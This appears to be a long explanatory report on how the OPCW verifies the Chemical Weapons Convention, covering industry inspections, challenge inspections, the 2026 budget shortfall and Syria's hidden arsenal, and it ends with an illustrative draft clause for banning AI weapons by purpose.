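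## How inspectors check chemical plants

Companies write their own declarations, so the OPCW visits some of the declared sites to check them. By the end of August 2025 it had, by its own count, carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. An OPCW fact sheet, reprinted by India's National Authority in *Chemical Industry Inspections*, describes routine inspections as "cooperative events" in which the teams do not take an investigative approach. Routine inspections are most like audits, in which an outsider compares a company's records with its stock.

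### A visit to Alder Chemicals

Alder, the imaginary company above, expects to make enough thiodiglycol in 2026 to be open to inspection under Schedule 2. The treaty text in Acts Online requires a first inspection of newly declared sites of this kind within a year. Later visits depend on an algorithm that weighs a site's apparent risk, based on its declarations, and the time since its last inspection.

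Before leaving The Hague, the inspectors read Alder's declarations, test and pack their equipment, and draft a plan. The Director-General signs a mandate that names the site and the aims of the visit, and the team may not go beyond it. The OPCW then notifies Alder's government, which has an hour to acknowledge. A government may object to an individual inspector at almost any time. But under the treaty's verification rules, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it cannot remove anyone from a team once notified of that team's inspection. Otherwise it could stall a visit by rejecting one inspector after another.

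According to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a team usually has two to four members, or up to six if it will take samples. At the airport, officials check the inspectors' passports and mandate, break the seals on their bags and compare the equipment with an approved list. They may hold back anything that does not match. They then have 12 hours to get the team to the plant.

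The visit starts with a briefing of up to three hours by Alder's managers. The inspectors need it because declarations do not describe manufacturing processes, and the team arrives knowing little about how the plant works. The managers explain the layout, products and safety rules, and should also mention any other scheduled chemicals on the site. At Alder, that means the nitrogen mustard in the research laboratory. The amount is too small to declare, but Alder would do well to mention it because the team also checks that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

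After a tour, the inspectors follow the thiodiglycol through the plant. They look at the stores where raw materials arrive, the pipes into and out of the reactors, the control equipment, and the areas for waste and rejected batches. They choose what to examine but may not operate anything, so they have to ask the staff to run a pump, for example. They may interview any employee, with government officials present. If an official objects that a question is irrelevant and the team leader disagrees, the team submits the question in writing and can record a refusal to answer in its report.

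At a Schedule 2 site the inspectors also check quantities against the company's records. Suppose Alder's records show that it began the year with half a tonne of thiodiglycol and has since made 9 tonnes, sold 7.8 and lost 0.2 as waste. Its tanks should then hold 1.5 tonnes.

The team may also ask for a sample, though it often does not. In a paper for the treaty's first review conference in 2003, the OPCW reported that sampling had played a smaller part than expected and that inspectors had used its analytical equipment at only one industry inspection. More recently, only one of the six inspections Britain received in 2024 at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals included sampling, as did one of three in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

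Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with Alder's managers and the officials. The team leader signs the findings, and an official countersigns to show that the government has taken note of them. The team drafts its final report within ten days, the government may add comments, and the Director-General receives the report and any comments within 30 days of the visit. If nothing needs clarifying, a letter closes the case.

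### Notice, length and access

The rules are strictest for the most dangerous chemicals. In every category, the two sides can agree to extend a visit. The table draws on the Indian and British guides and on the American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015).

| Category | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Where inspectors may go | Limit on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country; 72 for a first visit | No fixed limit | The declared facility, but not the wider site | Set by the OPCW for each facility |
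| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | The declared plants; other areas under an agreement for that site or managed access | Two a year per site |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | The declared plants; other areas to clear up an ambiguity | Two a year per site, and a cap for each country |
| OCPFs | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | The declared plants, with managed access if needed; other areas to clear up an ambiguity or if the government agrees | Two a year per site, and the same country cap |

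Access to records also depends on the type of site. Inspectors routinely check quantities at Schedule 2 sites, but at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs they see the records only if the government agrees that this would help.

Five days' notice would give a guilty company time to empty and clean a reactor. To avoid detection, the company would also have to make its stocks, paperwork and employees' answers agree, which is harder. Still, two to four inspectors with one day at a large site would struggle to expose a well-prepared lie, and the rules for these two categories do not seem designed for that.

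The country cap covers Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs together. Each year, a country can receive at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year, and one with 340 or more can receive up to 20.

### What a visit can and cannot establish

At Alder, the team can establish that the plant makes what the company declared, in roughly the declared amounts, and that the equipment and raw materials are consistent with that product. It can also report that it found no sign of undeclared Schedule 1 production in the places it examined. Checking for such production is the main purpose of a visit to an OCPF, where the company has declared no scheduled chemical for the team to measure.

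These findings cover only the buildings inspected, on the days of the inspection. The team cannot know what Alder will make next month or what a sister company is making in an unmarked shed 50 kilometres away. Also, if the measurements of Alder's 9 tonnes are uncertain by 1%, 90 kilograms could disappear without anyone noticing. That amount would matter a great deal to a terrorist, though little to an army.

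The team also cannot follow the product after it leaves the plant. Alder's invoices show that a printing firm bought 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol, and an inspector can confirm the sale. But the inspector cannot check whether the printer used it in ink or passed it to somebody making mustard gas, because that would mean inspecting another company, perhaps in another country. The printer may get its own inspection if it consumes enough to declare, but below that level the OPCW will not ask what it did with the chemical.

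Inspectors check a plant's declared purpose by looking for signs that contradict it, such as missing stock, a reactor with unexplained safety equipment or a product that should not be there. A plant would pass inspection if its owner intended to make weapons later but had not yet done anything about it.

The British guide says that inspections are meant to build confidence and to deter. They can do both without inspectors knowing anyone's intentions. A government that wanted to hide weapons production inside a declared plant would have to involve managers and accountants and be ready for inspectors at a few days' notice. It would probably prefer a secret site, even though it would lose the cover of an ordinary business. Routine inspectors cannot go to undeclared sites. Only a challenge inspection can reach one against the government's wishes, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

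### Keeping trade secrets

Much of what inspectors see at a plant would be valuable to its competitors. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex requires inspectors to work in the least intrusive way that still lets them do the job, and to request only the information they need. A government may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them. The government must still show that it is complying with the treaty.

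Managed access lets a site hide secrets while giving inspectors enough access to determine whether it is complying with the convention. If a control screen at Alder displays the temperatures and timings for a profitable pesticide, the staff can cover the screen and let the team examine the pipes and storage tanks. In a challenge inspection, the site can even ask inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

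For Schedule 1 facilities and most Schedule 2 sites, the government and the OPCW settle much of this beforehand in a facility agreement. The agreement specifies which areas inspectors may enter, how they take samples, which records they see and where the site keeps confidential papers.

Chemical analysis needs its own restriction because a full analysis of one sample could reveal a company's recipe. American rules allow inspectors to test only for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless otherwise agreed after consulting the company. This sensibly keeps the other ingredients secret, but it also means the tests would miss epibatidine or any other unlisted poison.

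The final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the OPCW keeps it confidential. If necessary, staff make the information less sensitive before sharing it with anyone besides the Secretariat and the inspected state. The secrecy reassures companies, but it also means outsiders have to judge the system mostly by the number of inspections.

### The odds of a visit

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states, its full target for the year. It told its Executive Council in March 2026 that 11 of these were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at OCPFs.

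There are roughly 5,000 declared sites worldwide, so 200 inspections a year give the average site a 4% chance of a visit in any year. If each year were an independent draw at those odds, a site would have about a 34% chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

The average hides large differences between categories. The next table assumes 24 Schedule 1 facilities, 400 sites each for Schedules 2 and 3, and 4,000 OCPFs. These are round numbers based on counts from the 2010s, so the results are approximate.

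| Category | Assumed sites | Inspections in 2025 | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 | 11 | 46% | Over 99% |
| Schedule 2 | 400 | 49 | 12% | 73% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 22% |
| OCPFs | 4,000 | 130 | 3% | 28% |

The true odds of a visit are somewhat higher for a site that is open to inspection, because the assumed totals include declared sites below the inspection level. According to the British guide, Schedule 2 sites in the UK are visited every three to four years on average, far more often than the table implies. The OPCW also weights selection by risk and by the time since the last visit, so a plant is more likely than average to be visited if it appears risky, and less likely if inspectors were there last year.

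British records can be used to check the figure for OCPFs. From 2016 to 2025 Britain declared an average of 77 such sites a year and had 40 inspections of them in total. That gives each site about a 5% chance of inspection a year, or 41% over a decade. This is higher than the world figure, even though the period includes the pandemic, when inspections almost stopped.

### Whether inspectors go where the risk is

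Nearly two-thirds of the visits in 2025 went to other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), plants that had declared no scheduled chemicals. The share is high because OCPFs make up most of the declared sites and many have equipment versatile enough to make other chemicals. An individual Schedule 2 plant is still about four times as likely to be visited as an individual OCPF, which broadly fits the risk.

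Schedule 3 fits less well. On these figures, a plant making hundreds of tonnes of phosgene is slightly less likely to be inspected than one making an unscheduled solvent. A possible justification is that a bulk plant built for one product may well be harder to convert than a small multipurpose one. But an algorithm cannot give much weight to a plant's versatility when OCPF declarations contain so little information about it. Member states can propose OCPFs for inspection, which may supply some of the missing information.

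The country cap distorts selection further. In a country with 1,000 Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the maximum of 20 visits a year gives each site at most a 2% chance of a visit in a year, or 18% over ten years. In a country with 20 such sites, the formula allows four visits, so the chance could be as high as 20% a year, a tenfold difference that nothing about the chemistry justifies. The United States is one of the countries held to the 20-visit maximum.

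The cap also affects countries with medium-sized chemical industries. In 2015, 2016, 2019 and 2024, Britain received the maximum number of inspections allowed under the treaty's formula. If the algorithm had selected another suspicious British plant in one of those years, the OPCW could not have visited it until the following January.

There is a reasonable political case for the cap. Governments with large chemical industries did not want inspectors arriving every week. The treaty also makes equitable geographical distribution a factor in selection, so every member can see that others are inspected too. This helps keep 193 governments in the system, but it means that the choice of sites depends on fairness between countries as well as risk.

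### A quarter of the budget missing

The OPCW had planned to do more. Its members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in the budget decision, OPCW (2025). The 2027 figure may have changed, because the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on a new draft budget for 2027. In March 2026, the then Director-General warned that insecurity, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing its 2026 plan.

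On 23 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. Most of the gap was unpaid dues from the United States, the largest contributor, according to Deutsch's Reuters report, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, put the unpaid total at about €20 million.

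Signs of trouble had appeared in October. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted that the State Department itself had said the work of the two agencies concerned directly advanced American national security. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, wrote that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

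OPCW members have paid late before. In November 2025, 32 states were in arrears, and earlier that year the organisation had taken €3 million from its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to cover late dues. But the fund's target level is only €8 million to €9 million, less than half of the 2026 gap. That gap equals about 60% of the €33.2 million that members allotted to verification for 2026. Salaries and building costs are hard to cut at short notice, so a sudden shortage tends to reduce spending on travel and missions, including inspections.

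Dallafior ordered all parts of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December to take stock and review plans for 2027. Deutsch reported that the destruction of munitions in Syria might have to stop as well. A one-month pause would have a modest effect on industry inspections. The OPCW completed 46 of them in roughly the last twelve weeks of 2025, so a similar December would have included about 15 of the 210 planned for 2026.

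A longer stop would be far more serious. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports Dallafior's warning that operations could cease from 1 January if members did not pay. Companies and governments would still have to file their declarations for 2026, but no inspectors would travel to check them.

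## What happens when a state is suspected of cheating

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites, so they would miss a weapons programme hidden somewhere else. The Convention also lets a government that suspects cheating demand an explanation, have inspectors sent to a place it chooses, or call for an investigation of an attack. In grave cases, the OPCW's members can take the matter to the United Nations.

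### From a question to an inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance should, if possible, ask it first. The other state has ten days to provide enough information to settle the doubt. The accuser can also send its question through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours and inform all member states. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council may call on the Director-General to assemble a group of experts, and the accuser can request a special session of the Council. If the matter is urgent or remains unresolved after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of the full Conference.

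This procedure puts pressure on the accused state but does not require it to admit inspectors. Russia replied to the five governments that asked about Navalny's death, but a reply need not contain anything that an outsider can check.

In principle, a challenge inspection can get inspectors into any location under a State Party's control. Any other State Party may request one, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion and file the request with the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspection team arrives.

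The Council doesn't have to approve the inspection, but it can stop one within 12 hours, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Getting enough votes in that time would be hard even for a state with many allies, because stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. The inspection therefore proceeds if 11 members don't vote to stop it. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, neither takes part in the decision but the threshold stays at 31, so nine members are enough.

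Under the Convention's Verification Annex, the accusing state draws a perimeter around the suspect site. The accused state may propose a different one and negotiate over it. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the accused state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can watch the exits and examine departing vehicles, except private cars. The state must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Managed access applies inside the perimeter too, and the inspection may last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

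A state could therefore have five days between learning of the request and letting inspectors in. For about the first day, it need not record what leaves the site. That is long enough to drive away many drums of chemicals, though removing chemical traces from a building is harder.

The inspection team reports the facts and how well the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

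### A procedure that nobody has used

The OPCW received no request for a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use between 1997 and July 2025, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). It still trains for both, and 13 inspectors practised with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025.

The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking the Convention, so a lack of suspicion cannot be why it has never asked for a challenge inspection of any of them.

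The risk of finding nothing is a more plausible explanation. A government may have to reveal intelligence to justify its request, and if the inspectors come too late or go to the wrong building, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence. It can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military laboratories. These are sensible reasons for caution, but governments seldom explain why they did not act, so it is hard to know how much these reasons mattered.

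The OPCW says that the procedure dates from a different security and political environment, and that states have asked for improvised missions instead. In the past decade it has run such missions in or for Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine. This is the best documented explanation, but it covers only part of the problem. Britain and Ukraine, for example, invited the OPCW to examine chemicals on their own territory, and an invited team does not need a legal right to demand entry. Nobody has found a similarly easy way to look for a secret stockpile in a country that denies having one.

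Syria was a special case because, when it joined the treaty, the Council authorised inspectors to visit any site that a member named as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered such an inspection after the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. A challenge inspection would have added little to the inspectors' legal powers, and they would still have faced the war and an uncooperative government.

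By May 2025, 51 members had not designated the airports or other points where an inspection team could enter, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. These gaps could delay a challenge inspection, but they hardly explain why nobody has ever requested one. The threat of an inspection may still deter some governments from building a secret plant, though probably less so after 28 years without one.

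### Attacks, the United Nations and Sudan

An investigation of alleged use begins after somebody reports an attack. A state can request one as a form of challenge inspection, or trigger one by asking the OPCW for help as a victim. After a request for help, the Director-General has 24 hours to open an investigation and normally 72 hours to produce a first report. If the attack involves a country outside the treaty, the OPCW assists the UN Secretary-General, who has a separate and older power to investigate.

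If the Council concludes that a state has broken the treaty, it can ask the state to correct the violation by a deadline. The Conference can then suspend some of the state's rights and recommend collective measures to the other members. In cases of particular gravity, either body can bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The OPCW cannot impose economic sanctions or authorise force. The Security Council can, but any of its five permanent members, including Russia, can veto these measures.

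All of this happens only if a government is willing to start it. In May 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024, during the country's civil war. Sudan denies this. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General told the Council that the governments concerned were in dialogue under Article IX. He said that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for anything more, and that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

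This restriction protects the Secretariat from the charge that it chooses which states to target. It also means that an accusation can go months without an inspection because no member has made a good enough case or wants to press one.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria has tested these arrangements more than any other country. In August 2013, sarin-filled rockets hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus, killing roughly 1,400 people, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Syria was not yet a member, so the UN investigated with help from OPCW staff and confirmed the sarin. On 14 September, President Bashar al-Assad's government acceded to the Convention. It did so under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026).

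Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country in 2014, in the middle of a civil war, and other members then destroyed them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that by 2016 people thought the programme was gone.

The OPCW's own staff had doubts much earlier. In 2014 the Secretariat set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check Syria's account against interviews, samples and documents. The team found 26 issues that Syria had not properly explained. Only seven were resolved by March 2026, and the remaining 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared nerve agents and other weapons. Syria had declared 26 locations, while the Secretariat had information about more than 100 others, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination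 of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

The attacks also continued. According to Arab News' *Syria accused of flouting Chemical Weapons Convention at UN* (2022), an American diplomat said in April 2022 that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons at least 50 times during the war and at least eight times since joining the Convention. The eight appear to include only attacks that international investigators had attributed to the government by then.

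### Naming the attackers

Syria denied using chemical weapons, so the OPCW needed to establish both what had happened and who was responsible. Its members gave these jobs to different teams. The Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in 2014, determines whether somebody used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who used it.

In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and blamed the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017.

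In June 2018, OPCW members, none of whom has a veto, voted to have the Secretariat itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team takes cases where the Fact-Finding Mission found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and on which the joint OPCW-UN team had not reported. The team's fifth report, in January 2026, covered its seventh incident, at Kafr Zeita. The team reached most of its conclusions from outside Syria, which did not let it in until February 2025.

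The team's mandate covers only Syria. For any other country, the OPCW's members would have to authorise a similar investigation case by case.

### Taking away a vote

The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the places where it had made and stored the weapons for those attacks, declare every chemical weapon it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. The demand covered sarin and any chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". This phrase applies the general-purpose criterion, so Syria did not have to declare chlorine meant for treating water.

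Syria did none of it, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended several of its rights, including its right to vote in the OPCW, on a motion that France introduced for 46 countries. The Oman Observer reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran were among those who voted against. The organisation had never punished a member in this way before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

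Losing its vote at the OPCW was a small penalty for a government fighting for survival, and there is no sign that it changed anything. Assad's government never completed any of the three measures. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes the whole period as "11 years of obstruction by the former regime".

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024, and the OPCW wrote to Damascus the next day to say that Syria's obligations had not changed. The new government promised to cooperate. In February 2025 an OPCW Director-General visited Syria for the first time, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites the following month. Former weapons experts gave interviews, and the authorities handed over tens of thousands of pages of records. By November the OPCW had enough evidence to conclude that the old government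 had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of its declaration.

Progress was slow even though the host government was willing. Israeli air strikes forced the OPCW to postpone a mission in July 2025, and threats to UN premises drove its staff out of the country in March 2026. At one site, inspectors had found corroded barrels buried in the soil. Laboratories identified one chemical warfare agent in the first samples and a second in later ones.

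The largest discovery came in May 2026, when a team reached several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). The bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Six months earlier, the Director-General had told members that he expected to find parts of the secret programme in the northwest, around Latakia and Tartus, but his staff could not get there safely.

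In June Syria added the new finds to its declaration, including another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) reported that in August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. In September an American diplomat told the Security Council that a trust fund covered the expected costs of the Syrian missions through 2027, according to the United Nations transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

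The Executive Council had already restored Syria's rights on 9 July. Sixty-six countries co-sponsored the decision, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The Council adopted it by consensus, with both the United States and Russia in favour. The 2021 terms required Syria to complete all three measures first, and on 24 May the Director-General reported that it had completed none. The Council could restore the rights anyway because the members had adopted *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025) in November 2025, which let it take account of "any progress made".

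The members dropped their own condition for lifting the penalty because the government they had punished no longer existed, and its successor was opening sites and handing over documents. Keeping the penalty until Syria had fully accounted for its chemical weapons would have punished the people who were providing that account. The next government to cheat could expect the same leniency, but it could not easily follow Syria's example, since the penalty was lifted only after the government that cheated had fallen.

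### Whether the ban failed in Syria

There is a case that the treaty failed. A state joined it, kept part of its arsenal, gassed people for years and hid the evidence until rebels overthrew its government. Neither the inspectors nor the suspension stopped it, and nobody used the treaty's strongest tool.

Defenders of the Convention can answer that Syria's cheating had consequences for Syria, could be proved and was condemned. The claim that it could be proved is the strongest. The Secretariat said for more than a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the bombs and rockets of May 2026 confirmed this. Investigators also attributed attacks to the Syrian air force without entering the country. Many states condemned Syria, but 49 of the 136 that took part in the 2021 vote opposed the suspension or abstained.

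"Costly" is harder to defend. Assad's largest loss by far was the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals he surrendered to avoid air strikes, before anyone had caught him breaking the treaty. Most of the attacks that investigators later documented used chlorine, which is much less lethal than sarin. The loss of the stockpile may well explain this and may have saved many lives, although chlorine was also easier to deny. Sarin had not disappeared either, and was used in an attack on Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's heaviest penalty for the cheating itself was to suspend some of Syria's membership rights.

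On balance, the Convention disarmed Syria of most of what it declared and exposed much of the rest, but it did not stop the chemical attacks. The general-purpose criterion played a limited part in both outcomes. If the treaty had banned only the chemicals on its schedules, Assad could have handed over his sarin and gone on using chlorine without breaking it. The criterion made chlorine attacks a breach too, and Assad's government generally denied the attacks instead of arguing that they were lawful. The dispute was therefore about what had happened, which the criterion could not settle.

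The inspectors had considerable success in finding the facts when they could get samples, witnesses or documents, but they could not search a country whose government obstructed them. Whether they got access, and what happened when they did not, depended on politics. The threat of air strikes brought Syria into the treaty. A Russian veto ended the UN's joint investigation, a vote in The Hague created its replacement, and a civil war finally opened the sites.

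In September 2026 Russia's representative was still telling the Security Council that the OPCW's staff had spent more than ten years politicising the Syrian file and artificially dragging it out. The argument was always convenient for Russia, Assad's main protector, but it is much harder to defend now that the inspectors have found the missing bombs.

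## What a ban on AI by purpose would have to say

In Syria, nobody disputed that a rocket full of sarin was a chemical weapon. Governments have no comparable definition of a forbidden AI system. Trying to draft one on the Convention's model is the easiest way to see whether governments could write it.

### An illustrative clause

The illustrative clause below follows the structure of Article II as closely as possible, with an AI model in place of the toxic chemical. No government has proposed it.

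> 1. "AI weapon" means each of the following, together or separately:
>
> (a) a trained AI model that its holder intends for a prohibited purpose, or whose adaptation, connections to other systems or scale of operation do not fit the lawful purpose its holder claims;
>
> (b) a device specifically designed to carry out a prohibited purpose using such a model;
>
> (c) equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with such a device.
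>
> 2. The prohibited purposes are:
>
> (a) to attack people whom no human has decided to attack;
>
> (b) to disable services that civilians need to survive, such as hospitals and water supplies.
>
> 3. No party may develop, hold, transfer or use an AI weapon under any circumstances.

### Weights, systems or acts

The Convention starts from toxic chemicals, which people can store, ship and destroy. The closest thing in AI is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a ban on holding certain weights could apply before anyone was harmed, as the ban on holding chemical weapons does.

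It is much harder to judge the danger of an AI model from its weights than to judge the danger of a chemical from its composition. Sarin is poisonous in anyone's hands, but what a general-purpose model does depends on the instructions people give it, the data it can read and the machines it can control. A company can use a model to answer customers' emails while an army uses an identical copy to pick targets. Deleting weights is also less final than burning mustard gas, because any copies on other computers remain usable.

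Another option is to ban a deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, its sensors and any weapon it controls. Purpose is far easier to see here, just as fins and a nose disc revealed the purpose of the cylinder at Kafr Zeita. Diplomats discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva have taken this approach. The draft *Rolling text* (2025) from GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts on the subject, describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The description avoids a dispute over what "AI" means by leaving the term out. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the military-technology researchers Lamberth and Scharre consider the term ambiguous enough to cause trouble in any agreement.

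A deployed system may exist only briefly before an attack. An army could keep ordinary drones in a warehouse and targeting software on a server, and combine them on the morning of a war. The Convention avoids this problem for gas shells by covering a weapon's parts "together or separately", but that wording would not work for an ordinary drone, which has too many other uses.

A rule could also forbid only an act, such as an attack in which software chooses the victims. This would be the easiest rule to write, but like the Geneva Protocol of 1925, it would leave all preparation for the act legal.

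The illustrative clause covers both weights and deployed systems, but it treats weights as a weapon only when the holder's intentions or the model's setup point to a prohibited use. A developer could therefore publish a general-purpose model without violating the clause, even if some people who downloaded the model later did.

### Which purposes to forbid

The Convention bans toxic chemicals except for four permitted purposes, one of which is military use that does not depend on poisoning anyone. Armies could accept this because they had renounced poison as a method of war. The same wording for AI would allow armies to use it only where they did not depend on it for fighting, and armies that want AI for reconnaissance, missile defence and planning would not accept that.

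So the illustrative clause reverses the Convention's rule by listing the forbidden purposes and leaving everything else lawful. The clause would cover new models, as the Convention covers new poisons, but not a harmful purpose that the drafters overlooked or could not agree on. Mass surveillance, for example, is not on the list, and governments would have to negotiate to add it.

A ban by purpose also needs a forbidden purpose to refer to, which the American proposal of 1925 on gas exports lacked. Current law already forbids some of the purposes an AI ban would name. Attacks on hospitals and water supplies are generally unlawful in war whatever the weapon, so the second item on the list mostly restates that law. The first item would be new, and governments disagree about it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High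 Contracting Parties*, Russia said that it saw big advantages in autonomous weapons and no convincing argument for new prohibitions. It also wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the opposite view and proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using them would not risk breaking the law, partly because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces would adopt them.

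Even governments that wanted the rule would have to settle what "decided to attack" means. An officer who sends a drone to destroy a particular patrol has decided to attack those soldiers, but one who sends it to attack any soldiers it finds in a valley has left the choice to the drone. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva experts made a similar distinction in September 2026, between a particular formation that military personnel have identified and a category of targets from which the system selects.

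A ban would have to set a boundary for "human decision", just as the Convention needs one for "law enforcement", because circumstances can change between the decision and the attack. Ireland, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), warned that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the system runs. If an officer approves an attack on a patrol at nine and the drone finds it at noon, the soldiers may have surrendered in between.

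### What could replace types and quantities

A small waterworks with five hundred tonnes of chlorine would need to explain why it had so much. But having a thousand copies of an AI model isn't evidence of a harmful purpose, because copying a model takes almost no effort and one copy is enough to misuse it.

The clause replaces "type" with how the holder has adapted the model and what it is connected to. An army that claims to use a vision model for mapmaking has no reason to train it on thousands of pictures of soldiers or to connect it to a bomb release. The clause replaces "quantity" with the scale of operation. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS similarly calls on states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that an autonomous weapon can undertake on its own.

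Such limits would make it possible, in some cases, to compare a system's settings with its stated purpose. Suppose a navy says that a system protects its ships from missiles. Settings that let it fire for ten minutes at fast objects within five kilometres of the ship would fit that claim, but settings that let it search a coastline for three weeks and attack trucks would not.

The draft also borrows the idea of a permitted quantity. States could keep autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in "the minimum quantity necessary". A limit on quantity makes sense for hardware, but software is easy to copy. An army might justify 20 such drones for testing its defences. If it also owns 5,000 ordinary drones of the same model, it could copy the software onto all of them, so the limit of 20 would do little to restrict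 how many it could use.

Lamberth and Scharre point out that if a permitted system differs from a banned one only in its software, a state can update it after the inspectors leave. The owner of the naval system can change its settings just as quickly, whereas a state that wanted another 500 tonnes of chlorine would have to make or buy it. The substitutes for types and quantities are therefore reasonable evidence of a system's current purpose, but much weaker evidence of what its purpose will be a week later.

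### Four cases

Suppose a company sells farmers a drone with a vision model that finds diseased wheat. The model also recognises people, so the drone can avoid farm workers. An army buys fifty drones, changes their instructions so that they fly towards people, and fits them with grenades. Under a ban by purpose, the army's copies of the model would become AI weapons while the company's stayed lawful, just as a drum of phosgene can change legal status when it changes owner.

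The grenade release is good evidence of the army's purpose because inspecting wheat does not require one. The model provides no such evidence, because the army did not have to retrain it. The clause would not apply if the army had used the same model to mark vehicles in photographs for a human analyst, even if the analyst then passed the marks to the artillery.

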